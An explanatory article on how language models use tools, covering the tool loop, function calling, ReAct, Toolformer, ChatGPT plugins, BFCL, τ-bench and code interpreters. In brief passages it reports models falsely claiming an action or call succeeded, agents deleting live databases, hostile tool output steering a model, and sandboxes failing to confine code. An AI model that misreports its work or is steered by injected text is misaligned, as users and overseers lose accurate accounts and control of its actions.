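# How tools, code execution and computer use turn an AI model's knowledge into action

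## What a language model lacks until it is given tools

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, after which it can answer questions, translate, summarise and write programs. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known assistant built this way, and its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By itself, a model only produces text, so it can't book a flight, although it can explain how to. Tool use means connecting a model to other software (a search engine, a calculator, an email account, eventually a whole computer) so that the model can output a request to run that software and then continue from the result. Researchers had tried this earlier, but it reached ordinary users from 2023 onwards, and nearly everything that companies now sell as an AI "agent" depends on it.

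### What happens when a model answers

Software first splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens before it). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Current models also take in images, but they still produce text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text output for every model in the company's current range. This way of working limits a model in four ways.

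Training teaches a language model nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference sheet for one of the company's newest models, gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026, so the model was at least two months out of date at release. Anthropic also commits to keeping it available until at least September 2027, when the gap will be more than a year. Older models are further behind. The earliest cutoff in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* is August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, and the company warns that answers about anything after a model's cutoff may be inaccurate.

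A language model also lacks private information, such as a particular user's appointments for next Thursday, and a later training cutoff doesn't supply it. When OpenAI announced its first system for connecting ChatGPT to outside services, in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), it described the missing information as "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for the training data. Users can paste this information into the conversation, but they have to retrieve it themselves.

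Without tools, language models are unreliable at exact calculation. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how models cope with badly described tools, lists adding numbers among the simple things that language models often get wrong. It mentions this only as background and gives no error rates. Models make these mistakes because they produce the digits of a sum as they produce any other text, by generating a likely continuation, and nothing in that process requires an addition routine to run. Newer models get far more sums right than older ones did, but their answers are not guaranteed to be correct, as a calculator's are.

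When the model has finished, nothing outside the conversation has changed. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that, out of the box, a language model can only emit text, and that following any instructions in that text takes "another process". For a chat-only model, that process is a person. The model's answers can still have large consequences, but only through someone who reads them and decides to act.

### The tool loop

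Developers get round all four limits with the same procedure. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, contains the principle in one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." What the model does is write a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. A separate program around the model, the harness, runs the tool and passes back the result. Here is the whole cycle, with the notation of Hallinan and colleagues:

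1. The harness sends the model the user's question, q, along with a list of tools, T. Each tool has four parts {n, d, p, e}: a name, a description of what it does, the inputs it accepts, and the executable code. The model receives n, d and p. It never receives e.
2. The model generates text as usual. Where a tool would help, that text includes a tool call c = ⟨n, args⟩, which is the tool's name with values filled in for its inputs.
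3. The harness picks out the call and runs the code on those values, which yields a result r = e(args).
4. The harness adds the call and the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model continues, and its next words now depend on q, T, c and r together.
5. If the new text contains another tool call, the cycle returns to step 3. If it contains an ordinary answer, the loop ends.

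Anthropic illustrates this in its documentation with a question about the local weather. The model has one tool that finds the user's location and another that looks up the weather in a named place. It calls the location tool, the harness returns "San Francisco, CA", and the model then writes a second call with San Francisco as the input. The second call returns a temperature of 59°F and mostly cloudy skies, and the model answers the user and suggests bringing a light jacket. The model couldn't have written the second call at the start, because the city's name only entered its context (the text available to it) with the first result. A model that runs in such a loop and chooses each step based on the last one is an agent.

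The model stops when it calls a tool. At step 4, the harness sends the original messages again, together with the model's call, and the model reads everything from the beginning. People can also intervene through the harness, which can refuse a call, ask the user for approval, or stop after a set number of rounds. Application developers usually write and run the harness themselves. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and caps the number of rounds. If the loop reaches that cap, the developer has to send the conversation back for the work to continue.

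Using tools takes time because each call adds at least one round trip. Anthropic advises developers to leave tools out when the model can answer from training alone, as in translation or summarization.

### Moving a meeting

Take a user who asks an assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to a time next week when everyone can come.

A chat-only model asked to move a Thursday meeting can't look up which meeting the user means, who is attending or when those people are free. It can draft a courteous note to the attendees, explain how to reschedule an event in the user's calendar program, or find a suitable time if the user pastes in everyone's commitments. It might also occasionally reply that it has moved the meeting when the meeting is still on Thursday.

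A model can be given tools that let it read a calendar but not change it. *Google Calendar*, an entry in Anthropic's directory of add-ons for Claude, lists nine tools, five of which, judging by their names, only look things up: get_event, list_calendars, list_events, search_events and suggest_time. With only these five, the model can search for the budget meeting, read the list of attendees and find a time that suits them all, such as Tuesday at two. That is most of the mental work, but the user still has to open the calendar and make the change.

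The other four tools on the list, create_event, update_event, delete_event and respond_to_event, let the model write to the calendar. With them, the model can make one more call, to update_event, that identifies the meeting and gives its new time. The harness runs the call and the entry moves to Tuesday. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the user must approve each such action by default, though the owner of a business account can let certain actions run without approval.

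Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude can create, change or delete calendar events. A setup guide describes the calendar connection as read-only, while the support article and the directory listing both include those abilities. Because two of the three sources include them, they are probably available. Either description could fit the same model, because the difference lies entirely in what its makers have connected it to, not in how clever it is.

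### Scope of knowledge and scope of action

A model's scope of knowledge is the range of things it has information about or can reason about. A system's scope of action is the range of changes it is able and permitted to make in the world. A script that moves every Monday meeting to Tuesday has a small scope of action, though it has no knowledge. A chat-only assistant has no scope of action, even if its knowledge of scheduling is complete.

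An affordance is something that a system's surroundings allow it to do, such as send a message or run a program. A chat-only model may be able to write a correct update_event call, but it lacks the affordance to update the event because it has no harness to run the call. The model also needs permission to act. Google offers software developers one calendar permission for viewing events and a broader one for viewing and editing them. OpenAI makes the same distinction for the Google services that users connect to ChatGPT, so someone whose employer has approved reading but not writing can open a file in ChatGPT but may get an error when they try to update it.

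A read tool only fetches information, while an action tool changes something outside the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 publicly available tools, makes nearly the same distinction between "perception" and "action" tools, and adds a class of "reasoning" tools that analyse data or concepts without changing anything. Stein calls the set of actions an agent's tools together let it take in the world its "action space". Using downloads as a proxy for use, the study also found that action tools had grown to 65% of use by February 2026.

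An agent may be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. Stein points out that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, but also through a web browser if it has the user's login, or through a tool that runs code if it has the right access keys. Withholding the dedicated tool blocks only one of these routes. A single general tool can also allow more than dozens of narrow ones, since an agent that can click a mouse can attempt most things people do at a computer. Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, and that the tools determine whether its errors do any damage outside the conversation. The study cites agents that mistakenly deleted live databases, which they could do only because they had tools for modifying databases.

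### From chat to action, 2022 to 2026

Companies added reading and acting to their assistants at different times, and for a while kept them in separate products. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's earlier deep research product could gather and digest information but couldn't interact with websites, while its Operator product could use websites but couldn't analyse data. ChatGPT agent combined the two. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a briefing on the client meetings in the user's calendar, needs only tools that read. Another, buying the ingredients of a Japanese breakfast for four, also needs tools that act.

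In 2026, action tools spread into everyday products. Google built computer control into one of its models (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*) and later brought it to Apple computers (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). OpenAI introduced an agent for long office tasks (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*). It followed this with Dots, an agent for errands such as booking tables and ordering groceries, which was first offered to higher-paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. OpenAI's add-on for the Chrome browser still separates reading from acting. Its Chat mode reads the user's open tabs, while its Work mode can also fill in forms and send messages from them, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome*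 (2026).

| Date | Step | Announced or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT opens to the public as a chat-only system | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | First users get ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI |
| June 2023 | Developers get function calling | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude gains computer use, as a test version | Anthropic |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol, an open standard for tools, appears | Anthropic |
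| January 2025 | Operator acts on websites | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Deep research gathers and digests web sources | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | Claude gets a ready-made Google Calendar tool | Stein |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent works on its own computer | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | ChatGPT gets a ready-made Google Calendar tool | Stein |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash has computer use built in | Quiros |
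| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work acts across apps and files | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Dots carries out errands on a virtual computer | iAfrica |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT acts inside the user's Chrome tabs | OKdiario |
| November 2026 | Gemini operates apps and websites on a Mac | Friedman |

### Tool gain

A launch date doesn't reveal how much a tool helps. The simplest measure of that is the tool gain:

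**tool gain = success rate with the tool − success rate on the same tasks without it**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without a tool and 55 of the same 100 with it. The tool gain is 55% − 40% = 15 percentage points. (In relative terms the model solves 37.5% more tasks, which sounds rather better, so it's worth checking which of the two figures a company is quoting.)

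A 15-point gain with the tool is a net figure, since the model may have solved 20 new tasks and failed 5 that it used to get right. A model that already solves 90 of the 100 tasks can gain at most 10 points, however good the tool is. The choice of tasks matters most. On a hundred requests to move a meeting, the chat-only model scores zero, so the entire success rate with the tool counts as gain. On a hundred translations, the gain may be nothing, or negative if the model wastes effort on pointless searches. The comparison is fair only if the model, its instructions and its time limit are the same in both runs.

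Even with tools, a model's results depend partly on how the tools are described, because it chooses its calls from their names and descriptions, which can be poor. Hallinan and colleagues built tests that hid or removed this information, then had a second model study records of the tools in use and rewrite the descriptions. Their method beat earlier ways of documenting tools by 18.6% on average, without changing the tools' code.

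## Function calling: how a model asks software to act

A clear tool description helps only if the model can write a proper tool call, and most general-purpose language models in 2022 had not been trained to do that. Researchers first got them to write calls by putting examples in the prompt, and later by training them on text that contained calls. In June 2023 OpenAI released the trained version as a developer feature called function calling, which follows essentially the same procedure as the tool loop described above.

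### ReAct: reasoning and acting in turn

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to write a thought, then an action, and then wait for an observation. A thought is written reasoning, such as a plan for what to look up first. An action is a command to a tool, and an observation is what the tool returns. Formally, the researchers expanded the model's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from A returns an observation from the outside world, while a thought from L changes only the text the model reads next.

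For factual questions, the tool was a deliberately crude Wikipedia interface with three commands. The command search[entity] returned the first five sentences of a page, lookup[string] found the next sentence containing a phrase, and finish[answer] ended the task. The model got no extra training for the main tests, only a handful of worked examples written by people.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, 2 points lower than the 29.4% the same model got by reasoning without a tool. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than the model without the tool. In a sample of HotpotQA failures that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without the tool and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, which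 included getting stuck repeating the same step, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from trying ReAct first and falling back on the model's own knowledge if it had no answer after seven steps.

ReAct's more striking result was in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thoughts with actions produces results of this kind. In its experiments, performance depended instead on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms could lower it. That is a serious problem for ReAct as a theory of planning, but it doesn't affect the finding that ReAct reduced invented facts on HotpotQA. Developers still use the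 loop of thoughts and actions.

### Toolformer: training on calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call tools without paying people to label thousands of examples. They used GPT-J, a fairly small model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Given a few demonstrations, GPT-J inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary web text. The researchers ran the calls, removed those that didn't help, and trained GPT-J on the resulting text.

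A call "helped" if it made the text that followed easier to predict. The prediction loss over that text is

**L = −Σ wₜ · ln P(token t | everything before it)**

which is large when the actual words surprise the model. The weights w count only the next five tokens, fall steadily from 1/3 to 1/15, and add up to 1. L⁺ is the loss when the model has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call at all, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The rule is

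**keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ**

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

For example, the sentence "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers" might have a call containing the question "How long is the Nile?" just before the number. If the model gives each of the next five tokens a probability of 0.1 with no call, 0.2 with only the question, and 0.8 with the question and its answer (these figures are invented), the losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.22. L⁻ is the smaller of the first two, so the score is 1.61 − 0.22 = 1.39. The call stays in the training text if τ is 1 but is removed if τ is 2. Including the question-only case in L⁻ prevents a call from scoring well merely because its wording hints at the number.

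The real call about the Nile scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 by 23, because the text mentioned "85 patients (23%)", scored −0.02. But the rule measures predictability, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned a passage about a 1971 pop single and still scored 0.92. A stricter threshold removes such calls but leaves few training examples. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 cut the calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

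On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 14.8% with its calls switched off and 40.4% with them on, a tool gain of 25.6 points. GPT-3, a model about 25 times the size, scored 14.0%. The researchers encouraged tool use by letting the model start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens. Without this, it called a tool on only 8.5% of questions in one factual test. Toolformer also couldn't feed one tool's result into another, because GPT-J had generated every training call independently. It could not have moved a meeting, for example, since that requires finding the meeting before changing it.

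### ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which gave ChatGPT's users access to outside tools. To offer a plugin, a company wrote a manifest, a short file containing the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, and the address of a technical specification listing the requests its service accepted. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the description for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs". Users chose which plugins to turn on, and ChatGPT's software added the documentation for those plugins to the model's context.

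Twelve organisations built the first ChatGPT plugins, including Expedia and KAYAK for travel, OpenTable for restaurants, Instacart for groceries and Wolfram for calculation. Zapier's plugin linked ChatGPT to other applications such as Gmail. OpenAI added its own web browser and code interpreter.

Few people used the third-party plugins. In June 2023 Simon Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, reported a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plugins didn't yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. The remark came from a blog post that its publisher had since taken down. Willison himself used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day, but he hadn't kept using any third-party plugin. He quoted a plausible explanation from another writer, Matt Rickard: people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on the website,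 and people who don't know find it hard to steer a chat towards it. This evidence is thin because it rests on one second-hand remark and one man's habits, but OpenAI did drop plugins the following year. OpenAI's post launching plugins had also predicted open standards for connecting tools, a role MCP later filled.

### The function calling format

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needs a function that a developer has described to them. The models then reply with JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as labelled values. Developers describe each function in JSON Schema, a standard way of stating which values are allowed.

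One of OpenAI's examples is a function that ranks customers by revenue. Here is a complete exchange built around it, slightly simplified and with invented data. The developer first describes the function:

```json
{
  "name": "get_customers_by_revenue",
  "description": "Lists customers by revenue in a period, highest first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": {"type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
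      "end_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "limit": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of customers"}
    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date", "limit"]
  }
}
```

A user asks who the top two customers were in September 2026. The model replies with a call instead of an answer:

```json
{
  "name": "get_customers_by_revenue",
  "arguments": {
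    "start_date": "2026-09-01",
    "end_date": "2026-09-30",
    "limit": 2
  }
}
```

The developer's program reads this, queries the company's database and sends back the result:

```json
[
  {"customer": "Acme", "revenue_usd": 48200},
  {"customer": "Birch & Co", "revenue_usd": 31750}
]
```

The model then writes the final answer: "Your top two customers in September were Acme, with $48,200, and Birch & Co, with $31,750."

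As in any tool loop, the model only proposed the call, and the developer's code ran it and returned the result. The model turned "September" into two dates for the call, then turned the result into a sentence. In a note on the launch, Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct, with models trained to carry it out.

The developer's program might refuse such a call if the user has no right to see revenue figures, or if the model asks for ten thousand customers. OpenAI advised developers to get the user's confirmation before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase, partly because hostile text in a tool's output can steer the model. These checks exist only if someone writes them into the program. If the program runs every call as soon as it arrives, the model in practice decides which actions happen, even though the program carries them out.

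### Stricter formats and better-trained models

The first version of function calling didn't guarantee that a call would fit its schema. A model could leave out a required value or write "two" where the function needed the number 2. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced a strict mode that prevents these errors. At each step, the software gives every token that would break the schema a probability of zero and picks from the rest. Schick and colleagues had switched off Toolformer's calls in the same way, by setting the probability of the opening marker to zero. A strict schema guarantees only the form of a call, so if the model had put August's dates in the example above, the call would still have been valid but the answer would have been wrong.

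OpenAI had already added parallel calls in November 2023. A model asked to compare September with August can request data for both months at once, and the harness can run both queries together, which saves a round trip. This works only when neither call needs the other's result, so it wouldn't have helped with the location and weather calls described earlier.

The bigger change was in training, whose value the ReAct results had already suggested. PaLM's smaller versions did worse with ReAct prompts than with any other prompting method in the comparison, but after they were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the methods. The trained version with 8 billion parameters then beat the 62-billion-parameter version under every prompting method. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave function-calling models an extra tool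 for writing down their thoughts. It didn't help, and they suspected that the models had never learned to reason in that way.

Reinforcement learning can supply this. A model attempts a task many times with its tools, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes the more successful sequences of reasoning and calls more likely. The score covers the whole attempt, so a model can learn to chain tools, which it could not learn from Toolformer's separate calls. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, learned how and when to use tools through reinforcement learning. It can pause its reasoning to run a search or a calculation, then reconsider its approach based on the result. Researchers have since extended the method to longer exchanges. *MUA-RL* (2025), for instance, trains agents on conversations that involve both a user and tools.

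### The Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models call functions correctly. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that there was no standard test of this ability before it. A typical task gives the model a request and descriptions of some functions. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the request is about the return on an investment over five years, and the model has to find the compound-interest function and fill in the principal, the interest rate and the period.

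The benchmark breaks the call down into a tree of its parts, known as an abstract syntax tree, and compares those parts with a reference answer. Comparing the text letter by letter would fail correct calls that list their inputs in a different order. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the check allows differences in order and formatting but requires the right types, so the text "5" doesn't pass for the number 5. The check is easy to run on a large scale because the functions need no working software behind them, but it can't show whether the call would have solved a user's problem.

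Later versions of the test got closer to real work. The second added requests contributed by users. Some tasks offer only irrelevant functions, and the right response is to call none of them. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes the multi-turn part as 200 tasks that typically run for 3 to 10 turns in simulated environments, such as a file system and a support-ticket desk. Version 4 adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the test.

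Models now score close to the maximum on the easiest tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can do this on the original single-call tasks and still fail the multi-turn ones. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* likewise reports that leading models are strong on single calls and weaker on memory and long tasks. A company that advertises a Berkeley score should therefore give the version and the category, because scoring 90% on single calls no longer does much to distinguish a model.

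### τ-bench and the measure of reliability

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests a whole conversation. Yao and colleagues at Sierra built a simulated shop and a simulated airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent sees none of this and has to find it out by asking. To pass, it must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

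**r = r_action × r_output**

where each factor is 1 or 0, so a correct return with a missing figure earns nothing.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Those are averages over single attempts, and a shop that handles thousands of similar requests also needs consistency. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

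**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark then averages over all tasks. Say an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the trials, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21.4%. The more familiar measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be 100% here. It suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but it is no comfort to a customer whose refund went wrong.

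Two agents with the same average can differ a great deal on pass^k, as these invented results show:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on task 1 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Successes on task 2 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| pass^1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0% |

In the retail tests, GPT-4o's pass^8 was just under 25%. This is poor, but the figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task. It must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and bad at others. A business can manage that more easily than random failure, provided it can tell which tasks are which.

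Scores have risen a lot since then. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a compilation of published scores, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9%. This is a single-attempt average, which is consistent with a pass^8 anywhere from 51% to 92%. Published scores can also come from different versions of the test. One revision, which *MUA-RL* describes, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent has to guide the customer through fixing a phone. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench*, which covers a newer edition, listed a best score of 72.9% in June 2026, by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but it included only four models, and all four results were reported by the models' developers.

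*J-tau* (2026), which builds a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that some τ-bench tasks remain impossible or have no single right answer even after revisions, and that τ-bench's way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. In December 2025, Princeton deleted one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples given to the agent included test questions. Princeton now also scores agents on a cleaned-up set of airline tasks, and its *Benchmark* page rates consistency and safety alongside accuracy. The improvement since 2024 is too large to be explained by these faults, but a difference of a point or two between leading models means very little.

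### How calls go wrong

Yao and colleagues examined 40 retail conversations that GPT-4o failed. Four failed because of the test's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong inputs or gave the customer the wrong information. In one, a customer wanted to swap a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent called the right tool but chose the wrong lamp. Weaker models made cruder mistakes. GPT-3.5 made about two calls per task with order numbers or other identifiers that didn't exist, compared with roughly one every two tasks for GPT-4o.

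Another 25% were wrong decisions, including calls to the wrong tool or at the wrong time. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must first find out every item the customer wants to exchange. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second. The researchers also removed the policy to test how much models used it. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had relied largely on common sense. In the airline tests, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, its score fell by 22.4 points. The remaining 19% of failures were half-finished jobs, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer had asked for all of them.

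Even a strong model can fail when functions are badly documented. In one of Hallinan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 got a description of what each function did but no information about its inputs. It repeatedly called the functions without inputs and scored zero. The researchers' rewritten descriptions largely fixed the problem, raising the success rate to 0.86, against 0.95 with full documentation. Rewriting helped less in their chess test, where GPT-5 had to choose among four move-suggesting programs, each specializing in one phase of the game. Without documentation, it picked the best program 23.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Rewritten descriptions raised this to 40.1%, and correct ones to 64.4%.

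A model can also report success after a call has failed, since its closing message is generated text that the basic loop doesn't compare with what the tool returned. In τ-bench, a tool that rejects a payment returns a plain error message, which the model has to read and act on. If a developer's program hides the error or returns nothing, the model has even less information. τ-bench gives no credit for a false claim of success because it checks the database, and developers can run a similar check by reading the record back after each change and showing the user the stored entry. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a database check can miss policy violations. An agent that returns the water bottle without first asking Mei Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy and can still pass.

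## Running code: calculation, checking and building software

Each function in τ-bench's simulated shop does one job that a developer planned in advance. A code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, so it can also do jobs that nobody planned for. With it, a model can add up a column of figures, convert dates, sort ten thousand names or draw a chart. The program can only use the files, software libraries and network connections available on the computer where it runs.

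The tool loop stays the same, except that the tool call contains a program. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine its effects, though some sandboxes have failed to do so. The result is whatever the program prints, including any error message.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the average order value. The model writes a Python program that reads a column called "Revenue", but the program stops with an error because the file has no such column. The model then writes a second program that prints the column names, finds "Revenue (USD)" among them, and corrects the first program. The error message is useful evidence because it records what happened when the code ran, but error messages only reveal mistakes that stop a program. If the last row of the spreadsheet holds the total, the program will count that row as an order and report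 an average that is far too high, without producing an error.

### One problem in prose and in code

A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? In an example from *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), a model that reasons in prose adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves should be added, not subtracted.

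A program for the same problem might be:

```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
print(left)
```

This prints 74. The prose answer set up the calculation wrongly but did the arithmetic correctly, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. A program with a minus sign before `returned` would also print 62 without raising an error, because running code guarantees only that the computer carries out the written steps correctly.

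Code may help a little with the set-up too, because a quantity named `returned` is harder to subtract by accident. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their example programs and replaced the names with random characters, the method did worse than reasoning in prose on two tasks, one about coloured objects and one about dates. The names don't change what the program computes, so they must have been helping the model.

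### Calculation and checking

Gao and colleagues ran their main tests on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. They showed it a few worked examples, written either in prose or as programs, then gave it new questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Because about half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, they also built GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

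| How Codex answered | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| After reasoning in prose | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| With a program that Python ran | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Running code instead of reasoning in prose raised the score by 6.4 points on the original questions and by 38.1 points on versions with large numbers. Codex's prose reasoning was nearly identical across the two versions for 16 of the 25 questions the researchers compared, so it had mostly understood the large-number versions but got the arithmetic wrong.

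Most of the benefit came from running the program rather than writing it. When Codex had to write the program and predict its output, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems, barely more than when it answered immediately. The advantage over reasoning in prose on GSM8K also shrank to 2.4 points when the researchers sampled 40 answers from each method and took the most common one, probably because voting removes some of the same mistakes that running code prevents.

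Programs in this study ran once, at the end, so Codex never saw an error message. The code interpreter that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023 let GPT-4 run code, read the output and try again. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on MATH, a much harder set of problems, and varied only the instructions. GPT-4 scored 6.9 points higher when it was allowed a single block of code than when it was allowed none. With no limit on code, it reached 69.7%, and this further improvement could come from correcting its errors or from splitting the work into smaller steps.

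The researchers then told GPT-4 to verify its answer with code before finishing, which raised the score by another 3.85 points, to 73.5%. When they told it to verify the answer in prose, the score fell by 0.4 points. The gain from the first block of code came mostly from calculation, while the extra 3.85 points came from checking, which helped only when the model ran code to do it. A prose check relies on the same kind of reasoning that produced the answer, so it's not very surprising that it found little. Checking with code added 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry, where Zhou and colleagues suspect that many problems also require understanding a diagram.

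The paper's headline rise from 53.9% to 84.3% includes more than the gain from the tool. The 53.9% came from GPT-4 without the interpreter, using an earlier prompting method, and the 84.3% came from a vote among 16 attempts, weighted by the results of the code checks. Voting accounts for 10.8 of the 30.4 percentage points.

### Using an interpreter well

Companies don't always publish scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, gives a score of 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but no score without them, so readers can't calculate the gain from tools from it.

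Some researchers have recently taken the code interpreter's value for granted and studied why certain models use it better than others. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models of similar size a code interpreter. On SymBench, a collection of maths, logic and planning puzzles, Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 10.3%.

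The researchers had a larger model search the answers for four habits: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, splitting a problem into parts, and working backwards from the goal. Qwen3 checked its results in at least 96% of answers. It abandoned a failed approach in 44%, while the two weaker models did so in 9% and 7%. This comparison alone proves little, because Qwen3 is stronger in general and the habits may just be a result of that.

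A training experiment gives better evidence. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues took an existing method for training models to use an interpreter and added the four habits to its example solutions. Qwen2.5-7B's average on three maths tests rose from 44.7% with the existing method to 49.5% with the new examples, a relative gain of 10.7%. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised in coding gained 1.2 points, but Qwen3 fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. The researchers suspect that the new examples, which led to shorter answers, disturbed what Qwen3 had already learned. The same examples did help a version of Qwen3 that hadn't been through its later training. Good habits with an interpreter therefore seem teachable, at least to models that lack them.

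### From calculator to builder

Building software takes more steps than a calculation, so the agent needs a computer that keeps its work from one step to the next. The agent can read and change the project's files, and it can use a terminal to type commands that install a library or start a program. Most serious projects also have tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. The agent can learn what to fix from a failed test, even when the program runs without errors. Version control, usually a program called Git, records each saved change so that the agent or a person can compare versions and undo a bad edit. An agent with these tools is called a coding agent.

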